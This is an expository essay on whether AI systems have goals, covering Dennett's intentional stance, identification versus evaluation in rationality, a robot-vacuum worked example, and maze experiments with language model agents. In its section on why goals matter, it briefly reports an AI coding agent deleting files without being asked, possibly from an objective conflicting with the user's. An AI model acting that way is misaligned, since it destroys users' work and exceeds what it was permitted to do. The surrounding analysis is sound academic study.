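# Whether AI systems can be said to have goals: the intentional stance and tests of rationality

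## Goals, rationality and its two parts

A goal is a state of affairs towards which a system directs its behaviour. People ascribe goals to one another and to animals, companies and machines, as when they say that a cat wants to go out or that a chess program wants to trade queens. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such talk is more than a figure of speech when applied to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and about what evidence would settle the question. Much of the disagreement is about rationality, because explaining what a system does by what it wants assumes that it acts more or less sensibly on its wants. A system can fall short of this in two ways. It can understand its situation correctly and choose badly, or it can misunderstand its situation and choose well given that mistake. The main views differ on whether a system that does only one of these things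 well has a goal at all.

### Beliefs and desires

People ordinarily explain an action by citing a belief and a desire, a pair that the American philosopher Donald Davidson called the agent's "primary reason". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a light switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Without the desire, the belief would give her no reason to flip the switch, and without the belief, nothing would connect her desire to the switch. The same hand movement could also come from a different pair, for example if she wants to annoy a neighbour and believes that the switch rings his bell. The idea that beliefs and desires explain action has very broad support. Stephen Stich's *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* counts both Hume and Freud among the idea's adherents.

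The belief need not be true. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he wants to defend his honour and believes she has been unfaithful. She has been faithful, but the fact that he believes otherwise still explains the killing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) points out.

Even the usual definition of desire involves belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. Many philosophers refine this to being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The reference to belief excludes mere tics; without it, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to what seems good, to attention or to reward-based learning. The pleasure theory would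 be especially hard for a machine to satisfy. The broad sense of "goal" given above does not assume any of these theories.

Belief, desire and action are related, so an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a dog and unattended food. People take for granted that the dog wants the food, so its behaviour is good evidence of what it believes. With AI systems, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and has only behaviour as evidence.

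### Identification and evaluation

Rationality has two parts, identification and evaluation. Identification is correctly judging what situation one is in and what one's actions would bring about. Evaluation is correctly ranking the options, given a goal and a picture of the situation, and acting on that ranking. The division resembles an older one between epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe, and practical rationality, which concerns what to do. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) link that older division to the distinction in AI research between rational reasoning and rational behaviour, though they find no single definition of rationality that serves every purpose in the field.

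Knowledge of what one's actions would do belongs to identification, even though it concerns actions, because it is knowledge of facts about the world. A robot that is wrong about which corridor leads to the kitchen has a false belief, however well it chooses. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez draws the line in the same place. According to Kibble's account of his work in *Communication Breakdown?*, a theory of choice starts from the agent's information, which already includes the expected consequences of each action.

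Pollock, in *Rational Cognition*, argues that neither part of rationality reduces to the other. Choosing requires beliefs about the circumstances, so if forming a belief were itself a choice, it would require further beliefs, and so on without end. Choosing doesn't reduce to believing either, because one can conclude that one should do something and still not do it. The definition of evaluation therefore includes acting on the ranking, so a system that ranks its options perfectly but takes the third best has failed at evaluation.

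Evaluation also takes the goal as given. A system that chooses well for an unexpected goal makes no evaluation mistakes, but it will seem to make many if an observer scores it against the expected goal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suspect that something similar leads to reports that language models are irrational, because researchers judge the models by measures that differ from the aims of their training.

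An agent is subjectively rational if it acts well by its own beliefs, and objectively rational if it acts well by the facts. In Bernard Williams's standard example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the glass in front of him contains one, but it contains petrol. Drinking it would be subjectively rational but not objectively rational. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) add in *Which Reasons?* that how he formed the belief also matters. If a barman served him the glass and the liquid smells of gin, his evidence supports drinking. If he found it in a garage and it smells of petrol, his evidence supports leaving it alone, and drinking would be unreasonable even though it fits his beliefs. Fogal and Worsnip would rather drop the word "subjective", because some philosophers use it for what the evidence supports and others for what the agent believes. Evaluation concerns only the fit between an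 agent's beliefs and its choice, so the man in the garage would pass if he drank.

Identification is stricter than most accounts of rationality. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) imagine a man who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door that fell off a passing airliner. They do not think him irrational, because rationality concerns the success one can expect given what one has perceived. But he had the situation wrong, so an agent can fail at identification through no fault of its own. It can also fail through a bad choice. Russell and Norvig note that a pedestrian who never looks is not excused by not knowing about an approaching truck, since looking was the better action.

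### A worked example

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system favours. Suppose that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to reach its docking station (taking "wants" at face value for now). Its utility function gives 10 to docking and subtracts 1 for a trip to another room. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the dock's being in the kitchen and 0.1 to its being in the study. The expected value of each trip is then:

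- Kitchen: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8
- Study: 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0

Staying put is also worth 0, so by the robot's own estimate a trip to the study is no better. It should drive to the kitchen, although the dock is actually in the study.

This robot fails at identification, and whether it also fails at evaluation depends on where it goes. In the cases where identification succeeds, the probabilities are swapped, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the study and the study trip is worth 8.

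| Case | Where the robot expects the dock | Where it drives | Value of the trip by its own estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | Study | Study | 8 | Docks |
| Only identification right | Study | Kitchen | 0 | Does not dock |
| Only evaluation right | Kitchen | Kitchen | 8 | Does not dock |
| Both parts wrong | Kitchen | Study | 0 | Docks |

The robot is subjectively rational in the cases where its own estimate of the trip is 8, and it does what is best by the facts in the cases where it docks. When both parts go wrong, the errors cancel. The robot expects the dock to be in the kitchen, drives to the study against its own estimate, and docks by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar human case, in which someone bets heavily on a horse because of a hunch. If the horse wins, many would say that the bettor got lucky and was not guided by the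 fact that the horse would win.

Someone who watches only the robot's trips cannot tell whether it succeeded through competence or because two errors cancelled out. They also cannot tell whether it failed because it misjudged the dock's location or because it knew the location and chose badly. Watching for longer helps if the errors are haphazard, because they will not keep cancelling out, but not if they are systematic. For example, a robot that always expects the dock in the wrong one of two rooms, and always drives to the room it thinks less likely to have the dock, will dock every evening.

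An observer who knew the robot's probabilities and utilities could measure part of the failure directly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the belief-action gap as the expected value of the best available action minus the expected value of the action the agent took, both calculated from the agent's own beliefs. The lucky robot has a gap of 8 − 0 = 8, while the robot that expects the dock in the kitchen and drives there has a gap of zero. A companion quantity, the expected value of perfect state information, is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before choosing. A robot that knew where the dock was would always earn 10 − 1 = 9, against the 8 it can expect without knowing, so the information is worth 1. The gap and the value of the information add up to the agent's total expected regret, which is 9 for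 the lucky robot and 1 for the other.

Neither quantity depends on where the dock really is. If the robot were certain that the dock was in the kitchen and drove there, both would be zero, even though the dock was elsewhere and the robot failed to reach it. The gap measures evaluation, and the value of information measures how much worse the agent expects to do because of its uncertainty. To detect a confident false belief, a researcher has to compare the agent's beliefs with the facts.

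### Language model agents

Few AI systems come with a readable list of probabilities and utilities. An observer can instead record a system's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation but doesn't explain why the system acts that way. The vacuum cleaner's policy, for example, might be to drive to the kitchen with probability 0.95 whenever its battery runs low.

Much of the recent evidence concerns language model agents, in which a program runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a description of its surroundings, produces some reasoning and names an action, and the program carries out the action and returns a new description. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, in small mazes drawn in text. The model had to reach a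 goal square by moving up, down, left or right, and the researchers compared its policy with the best possible one.

In some mazes the agent needed a key to open a door. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves led towards the key. The agent may have wrongly treated the key as necessary, which would be a failure of identification. It may have represented the maze correctly and moved towards the key anyway, which would be a failure of evaluation. Or holding the key may have been something like a goal in its own right. Okcu and colleagues sort such agents' failures in nearly the same way, into misidentifying the state, preferring the wrong outcome and acting inconsistently with the available information. Arghal and colleagues also warn that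 consistent failure need not show that a system has no goal, because it may reflect limited capability, meaning limits on what the system can do at its best.

### What depends on the answer

The most immediate reason to care whether an AI system has goals is that they help predict what it will do. When an AI coding agent deletes files without being asked, it may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instructions, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes. Clearer instructions should fix a misunderstanding, but probably not a conflicting objective. Goals also matter because legal responsibility often depends on what someone intended. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari derived partly from American case law. The test grades an AI system on criteria such as whether it keeps its goals despite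 distractions, and uses the grades as thresholds for managing risk. Goals may also matter for welfare, because on some theories a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. But having goals would not by itself make a system a person. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people describe many non-persons, including animals, in terms of beliefs and goals.

The dung beetle helps distinguish the main views. It plugs its nest with a ball of dung. Russell and Norvig report that if someone takes the ball away on the way to the nest, the beetle keeps walking and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Perhaps it wants the nest sealed and falsely believes it still has the ball, or perhaps it has no beliefs or goals and is following a fixed routine.

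Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of interpretationism, which favours the first description if treating the beetle as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (his "intentional stance") explains its behaviour well. A formal offshoot scores each candidate goal by how well it predicts what the system does. A more demanding view requires a system to pass both the identification and evaluation tests, and the beetle fails the identification test. Representationalism requires internal states that carry the right content and play the right part in producing behaviour, so Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural and internal methods and proposes modelling goal-directedness as something that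 emerges from the interaction of many agents.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the sceptical position that talk of goals is useful, but that the intentional stance is a practical strategy with no implications for what a system really is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) replies that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one.

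## Dennett's view that goals are what make behaviour predictable

Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He thought it did not matter whether the system really has them, because the predictions are the same whether one speaks of a machine's desires or of its "goal-specifications". Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. Those who regard the intentional stance as a convenient practice, with no bearing on what a system is, can therefore cite the earlier paper, but the later claim needs an argument.

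### The three stances

In Dennett's main example, someone is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could take the physical stance and work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, but the player would have to trace electrical energy through every component until the computer printed its reply. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will not answer because it is unplugged.

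From the design stance, the player works from the program and assumes that each part does its job. People use this stance when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They will be wrong if the clock malfunctions.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from their design. A player's best hope was the intentional stance: treating the computer as a rational opponent, working out its best move given its goals and information, and expecting that move. The best move can depend on details such as whether the computer has information about the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail where those from the design stance would not, because a program can run exactly as designed and still play badly.

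The intentional stance seldom predicts the exact move in chess, but it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. Its predictions about people are similarly coarse. Dennett notes that nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though one may be very confident that he will side with the unions against his own party.

### How the strategy works

An observer who adopts the intentional stance first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. The observer then works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that the system will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do.

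Dennett's rule for beliefs is to ascribe to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A man who watched someone load a gun will struggle to convince anyone that he thought it was empty. Ascribing a false belief requires a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on a bar stool may correctly believe that he seems to see one and that the stool is a yard away. For desires, the observer starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to them.

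An observer who attributes beliefs to a system assumes that it has identified its situation mostly correctly. To predict what it will do, the observer also assumes that it will evaluate its options and choose well, given its beliefs and desires. In an example from Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone would predict that it will go for the cheese, and this prediction depends on assuming both that the mouse has noticed the cat and that it will act sensibly on what it has noticed.

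Dennett treats the two assumptions differently. He observes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first suppose that the person did not hear, did not know or wanted something else, and only then question the person's rationality. The strategy can therefore accommodate a failure of identification by changing the ascribed beliefs. Suppose someone moves the robot vacuum cleaner's dock from the kitchen to the study while the robot is switched off. An observer who credits the robot with a false belief about the dock's location can still predict its trips to the kitchen. A failure of evaluation is harder to accommodate, because if a robot might do anything given its beliefs, knowing those beliefs does not help an observer predict its behaviour.

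A robot might always expect its dock to be in the wrong one of two rooms, but always drive to the room it thinks less likely, and so reach the dock every time. An observer who sees only its trips will credit it with a true belief and a sensible choice, and will predict its trips correctly. For Dennett, a system's beliefs are those it has under the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour, so if no other interpretation predicts better, the robot has made no errors. Someone who thinks it has made two errors, a false belief and a bad choice, has to hold, as representationalists do, that its inner states determine what it believes.

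Dennett also argued that psychologists need to refer to beliefs, and cannot just link behaviour directly to the environment as the behaviourist B. F. Skinner hoped to. Suppose psychologists use rewards to train a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look different in length. If the training had tied his response to actual length, the illusion would not fool him. But everyone expects him to press the button under the line that looks longer, because he will believe it is longer.

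An observer needs some reason to expect rationality. The skill of its programmers provides that reason for a chess computer, and natural selection provides it for living things. Dennett thought that explorers on a distant planet could ascribe beliefs and desires to creatures quite unlike humans if they had reason to think that the creatures had evolved, because evolved creatures tend to respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. He acknowledged a circularity, since one can infer a creature's beliefs from its behaviour only by assuming something about its desires, and vice versa. The ascriptions are grounded in the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that evolution has designed it well.

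The intentional stance cannot explain rationality because it assumes it. Dennett compared this assumption to a loan. A theorist who describes a brain event as a signal or a command borrows intelligence, and must eventually repay the loan by finding a mechanism that performs the same function without anyone inside to read the signal.

### Real patterns

It is easy to invent beliefs and desires for anything. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. These attitudes would explain why it stays put, but Dennett does not count the lectern as a believer. We already knew it would not move and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so ascribing them added no predictive power.

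But whether ascribing beliefs or goals to something helps predict its behaviour seems to depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point by imagining Martians who know enough physics to predict every human movement particle by particle. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to people than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. So it might seem that people have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

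Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But he or another broker could have placed the order with countless other motions and had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't recognize all these motions as ways of ordering 500 shares, they miss a pattern that supports predictions.

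In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the idea of a pattern more exact. He printed six frames of 900 dots each, using a program that drew five black bars and added random noise, much more in some frames than in others. In one frame the noise hides the bars completely. Listing the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, giving the rule for drawing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

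A pattern in a frame of 900 dots can still shorten the frame's description when many of the dots are wrong. Picking out one dot takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions saves space as long as there are fewer than about 90 of them, or 10% of the dots. With the best possible coding, a frame in which a random 25% of the dots are wrong takes only about 730 bits, compared with 900 for recording every dot. If a random half of the dots are wrong, no coding saves space and the pattern no longer exists.

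Dennett then applied the test to a chess player in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so one could in principle play chess. An observer could predict its behaviour perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, but this would mean calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who recognised the chess player could instead predict the next move by working out White's best one. That prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might damage it, but it would take far less effort. For Dennett, goals are real in the same sense as the bars in the noisy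 frames.

For Dennett, the pattern in a system's behaviour does not need a matching structure inside the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains something like sentences that correspond to them. Dennett thought the brain might contain such sentences, but that this had not been proven, since many small processes shaped by evolution or learning could together produce orderly behaviour too.

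Two different patterns in the same behaviour can be equally real. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both predict her well over the long run, and each treats the failures as noise. Brown's interpretation implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she will not. Dennett thinks that even if she does, this need not show that Brown was right about her beliefs and desires, because Jones may have predicted better on other occasions. There may be no further fact about which beliefs and desires she had. The same would apply to a machine, so there may be two good accounts of what it wants that give different predictions in an important case.

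### Thermostats and other simple machines

Dennett accepts that the strategy works on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. One might grant it half a dozen beliefs, but he doubts that they are about heat. An engineer could connect the same device to other equipment and use it to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, without changing anything inside it. One can say only that the thermostat registers some quantity as too high or too low.

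Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also buys its own fuel and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and so gives its states more specific content. Dennett finds no point in this series at which real belief begins. People are so much further along it that almost nothing else could take the place of the world they are connected to.

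John McCarthy, a computer scientist who helped to found AI research, also ascribed beliefs to thermostats, mainly for engineering reasons. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Ascription is most straightforward for a machine of known structure, such as a thermostat, but most useful for one whose structure people know little about.

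McCarthy gave six reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when one has its complete code and could work out its behaviour without any concept of belief. For example, the program's current state may be hard to observe, and a full simulation may be a billion times too slow. A programmer can also trace a fault to a false belief and then search the code only for whatever represents that belief and caused it. To do this, the programmer has to separate failures of identification from other faults.

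Dennett treats a system as a whole rational agent, whereas McCarthy preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, since existing machines have only a few and not all have the same ones. He later gave the thermostat exactly three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, but defended ascribing them by comparing them to zero and one. Nobody needs a number system to count no things or one thing, but the number system works better when it includes both numbers.

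*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that would rule out ascribing goals to a thermostat. Under this condition, concepts such as belief and desire are legitimate only when they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The many ways of ordering shares would meet the condition, since only the broker's aim unites them. A thermostat fails it because one simple mechanical account already covers everything it does. Dennett's own test in *Real Patterns* gives a similar result, since treating the thermostat as an agent hardly shortens its description.

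### People who reason badly

People who reason badly are a problem for the view that having beliefs and desires requires rationality. Stephen Stich raised this objection in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981, reprinted 2011). When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, people first assume that he is not yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to keep the other two cents. Stich also describes an astronaut who can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. People explain such mistakes by citing beliefs and desires together with a failure of reasoning, and these explanations make perfect sense. An ideally rational agent, however, believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it cannot forget to draw a conclusion or get a sum wrong.

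The boy and the astronaut both fail at identification. Each has the information he needs but reasons poorly, and so forms a false belief about what his action will do. Stich's Smith, by contrast, knows that chocolate gives him a week of painful hives, but he buys a bar and eats it. If he would rather avoid the hives, he has failed at evaluation. People go on ascribing beliefs and desires without hesitation in both kinds of failure.

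Stich found two views of irrational people in Dennett's work, which he called the hard line and the soft line. On the hard line, an irrational person's beliefs cannot be coherently described, and an observer has to fall back on the design stance to predict what the person will do. Stich thought this plainly false of anyone who has miscalculated a bank balance. On the soft line, an observer starts from the ideal of a fully rational person and subtracts specific defects, such as a poor memory or weak arithmetic.

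Dennett never fully committed to either answer. In *True Believers* he writes that one starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward, which is close to the soft line. But he adds that when people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Stich also quotes his worry that building a fixed amount of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves. Dennett conceded that people learn which mistakes to expect from one another, but he held that they add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality. He also thought that a rigorous science of such mistakes would describe them from the design or physical stance.

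The soft line answers most of Stich's examples, but it weakens the assumption of rationality, which rules out less as the observer allows for more of the defects the evidence suggests. Dennett had recognized in 1971 that prediction becomes more cumbersome as an observer discovers more imperfections, until the observer has in effect dropped the assumption. He did not specify how irrational a system can be before it stops having beliefs, a question that later philosophers took up under the name of minimal rationality.

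Stich also attacked the appeal to evolution. Natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal to survive, and these need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but those beliefs may help it live longer. An invalid method of reasoning can also give the right answers in an animal's usual surroundings but fail elsewhere.

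Stich proposed measuring others against ourselves instead of against an ideal of rationality. On his account, when we credit someone with a belief, we are saying that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert the same thing. The similarity depends partly on the inferences they draw from it, which explains why we can easily attribute beliefs to people who make familiar mistakes but struggle when the mistakes are bizarre. It would also be hard to credit particular beliefs to a machine that pursued its ends very effectively but drew inferences in a pattern unlike any human one. Dennett's account would allow such a machine to have beliefs and goals as long as attributing them to it predicted what it did.

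### What Dennett leaves undefined

A prediction from the intentional stance can be only as exact as the idea of rationality behind it. Dennett declined to define rationality: "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say" (quoted in Datteri 2026, *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*). He did reject defining it as believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, or as logical consistency.

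Datteri points out that Dennett never tied the stance to decision theory, which ranks actions by their expected value. Even decision theory would not be enough, because an observer would still have to settle which actions the system is choosing among and how it calculates their consequences. In the vacuum cleaner example, the utilities, probabilities and three options were all given, so the best trip could be calculated, but Dennett's strategy doesn't provide any of these. Two observers can agree that the robot is rational, wants to recharge and has a low battery, and still disagree about whether it will finish cleaning the room first.

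Stich thought the problem was more basic. He doubted that anyone knows what it means to say that a system ought to have a certain belief, and asked whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices. It is also unclear whether a frog that sees a fly ought to believe that there is an insect there, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will get it something good to eat.

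The lack of a definition of rationality matters less when the system's task provides one. In chess, the rules and the aim of checkmate settle much of what counts as a good move. When a system's job is loosely defined, the observer has to decide what would be sensible before predicting its behaviour.

### Ascribing beliefs without assuming rationality

Datteri argues that an observer can ascribe mental states to a system without ascribing rationality to it, and vice versa. To ascribe rationality alone, an observer can use the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis. This involves specifying the system's goal, modelling its environment, making minimal assumptions about its computing limits and working out the best behaviour under those conditions. Anderson meant the goal only as something the behaviour serves, so using the method does not imply that the system has desires.

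To show that one can ascribe mental states without assuming rationality, Datteri returns to a robot vacuum cleaner that wants to recharge and believes that its dock is in the kitchen. An observer can't predict anything from this desire and belief alone, and also needs a rule that connects them to what the robot does or comes to believe. Datteri offers six such rules.

| Rule | What the observer assumes |
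|---|---|
| A | The robot does what is most rational given its beliefs and desires |
| B | It does what is least rational given them |
| C | If it wants to recharge and thinks the dock is in the kitchen, it turns towards the kitchen |
| D | The same as C, for any room |
| E | If it believes *a*, and also that *b* follows from *a*, it comes to believe *b* |
| F | If it believes *b*, and also that *b* follows from *a*, it comes to believe *a* |

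Only rule A belongs to the intentional stance. Rules C and D usually give the same predictions as A, but an observer can apply them without any idea of what is rational. Rule E is a valid form of inference and rule F is a well-known fallacy, yet both describe equally well what the robot will come to believe. The observer could also add a rule unrelated to rationality, for example that under certain conditions the robot turns in a full circle and stops. Datteri suggests that ordinary people may often think of robots as machines that have beliefs and goals but run on fixed rules, and calls this a kind of mentalistic design stance.

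The rules do not all support his argument equally. An agent that always minimises one utility function also maximises the same function with its signs reversed. An observer who sees only behaviour could therefore treat a robot following rule B as rational and wanting its battery to run flat. Rule B describes an irrational robot only if something else, such as knowledge of its design, shows that it wants to recharge. Rules C to F are harder for Dennett to accommodate. He could class them as design-stance predictions, but by his own definition the design stance does not involve ascribing beliefs and desires.

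The dispute about AI goals depends on which of the rules would have to be true of a system. Datteri studies how people think about robots and takes no position on whether robots have goals. But if an observer can predict a system well from beliefs, desires and fixed rules, then it is possible to explain its behaviour by goals without assuming that it is rational in general. That would help to make sense of systems that do well in some situations and badly in others.

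### Testing whether people assume rationality

Psychologists have tested whether observers assume rationality, most famously with infants. As Datteri describes the experiment, György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a ball that followed a curved path to a certain point. One group saw an obstacle in the way, so the detour made sense, while the other saw the obstacle behind the ball, where it gave no reason for a detour. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed the infants the ball taking either the curved path or a straight one. Infants who had seen the sensible detour were more surprised by the curved path, even though they had already watched the ball take it. They seem to have expected the ball to reach its goal by the shortest available route, which is a narrow idea of rationality but definite enough to test.

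Research on robots has mostly measured how readily people describe them in mental terms, rather than whether those descriptions help predict what the robots do. The most developed tool is InStance, a questionnaire that Serena Marchesi and colleagues published in 2019. It presents 34 scenarios, each in three photographs, in which a humanoid robot called iCub handles objects or interacts with people. Participants move a slider between two descriptions of each scenario, one in mental terms and one not. In one scenario, iCub leans towards a card player who has looked away, and the two descriptions are that it was trying to cheat and that it lost its balance for a moment. The average score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means that participants favoured the mental descriptions more.

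Datteri objects that the questionnaire measures only half of the intentional stance. Someone who chooses the cheating description attributes a desire to iCub but does not indicate whether they expect it to pursue that desire rationally. He also doubts that the descriptions divide cleanly into mental and mechanical ones. Saying that iCub "tracked" a girl's hand, which the researchers count as mechanical, arguably implies that it represents her hand internally. A high score is therefore weak evidence that people expect rational behaviour from a robot, and no evidence that the robot has goals, since Dennett's test is whether the predictions succeed.

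### Language models and unfamiliar situations

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald applied interpretationism to language models. They started from the idea that a model is a cultural technology like a library, which passes on what people have written and means nothing by it. New sentences are compatible with this idea, because they can inherit their meaning from the human text the model learned from. New names are harder to reconcile with it, because if a model makes up a name for a new thing and uses it to refer to that thing, no earlier human use explains the reference. The model's own intentions would explain it, and interpretationists can ascribe intentions to a model if doing so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald did not infer that models are conscious or intelligent, since interpretationism allows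 very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

Language models also resemble the chess computers for which Dennett recommended the stance. Their developers know how they trained a model but usually cannot predict its replies from its billions of numerical settings. Someone who asks the model to fix a program can still expect it to look for the bug, starting with the right file if the error message names one. The exact wording of its reply remains unpredictable, as with the politician's speech.

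It is less clear which desires a language model ought to have, since it has no biological needs from which to infer them. Its training suggests several, such as continuing a text in a likely way, satisfying the user, or producing whatever earned high scores during training. In most conversations these lead to the same reply. Like Brown and Jones, observers who attributed different desires to the model could all predict well for a long time and then disagree about an unusual but very important case.

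The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that success at predicting a system in familiar cases does not justify predictions about it in new ones. Maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues illustrate the problem. In a maze with a locked door, an agent that aims only to reach the goal square will pick up the key, and so will an agent that is also drawn to keys. Successful predictions in such mazes, however many, would not favour either description. The two descriptions predicted different behaviour only when the researchers removed the door and left the key.

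Dennett's work suggests a reply. He valued the intentional stance partly because it extends to new cases. In his argument against Skinner, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If someone moves the bar an inch further away, a law about bodily movements implies that the mouse will jab at empty air, whereas anyone who thinks it wants the food expects a fifth step. Dennett also had grounds other than past success for expecting rationality. He recommended the stance where there is reason to think the system is well designed, and such a reason can cover situations nobody has yet observed.

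The reply works only if the design is also good for the new situation, and Stich's point about evolution suggests that it may not be. Training, like natural selection, rewards whatever works in the situations that occur, and an invalid shortcut can work in all of them. The dung beetle's routine for plugging its nest works until someone takes away the ball. A defender of Dennett can accept this and hold that the beetle, or the maze agent, had different goals from those observers first ascribed, or none. That preserves the definition of a goal, because the best interpretation has to fit what a system would do in new situations as well as what it has done. But it gives a developer no way to know which interpretation is best before the new situation arises.

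## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

Dennett's test is whether ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict what it does, but he gave no way to measure how much it helps. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) provides a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). By this measure, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that an observer can predict it better by assuming the system is optimising that function than by guessing at random. MEG gives a number instead of a yes or no, which fits Dennett's view that real belief begins at no particular point between thermostats and people.

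### The formula

In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which before it moves left or right. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise.

An observer first needs to know what behaviour this utility function predicts. Predicting that the mouse will always reach the cheese would be too strict, because one mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues instead construct a range of model mice, from the worst possible to the best. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) They then find the model mouse that best predicts the real one, and subtract the accuracy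 of a random guess:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **U** is the utility function under test, and **π** is the system's actual policy.
- **D** is a decision. The sum, **Σ**, runs over all the decisions the system makes.
- **Pa_D** stands for whatever directly influences the decision, which here is the location of the cheese.
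- **|dom(D)|** is the number of options, so a random guess gives each option a probability of 1 / |dom(D)|.
- **π^maxent** is one of the model policies, and π^maxent(D | Pa_D) is the probability it gives to the decision the system actually made.
- **E_π** is the average over the situations and decisions that arise when the system follows its actual policy.
- **max** means that the observer uses whichever model policy gives the highest result.

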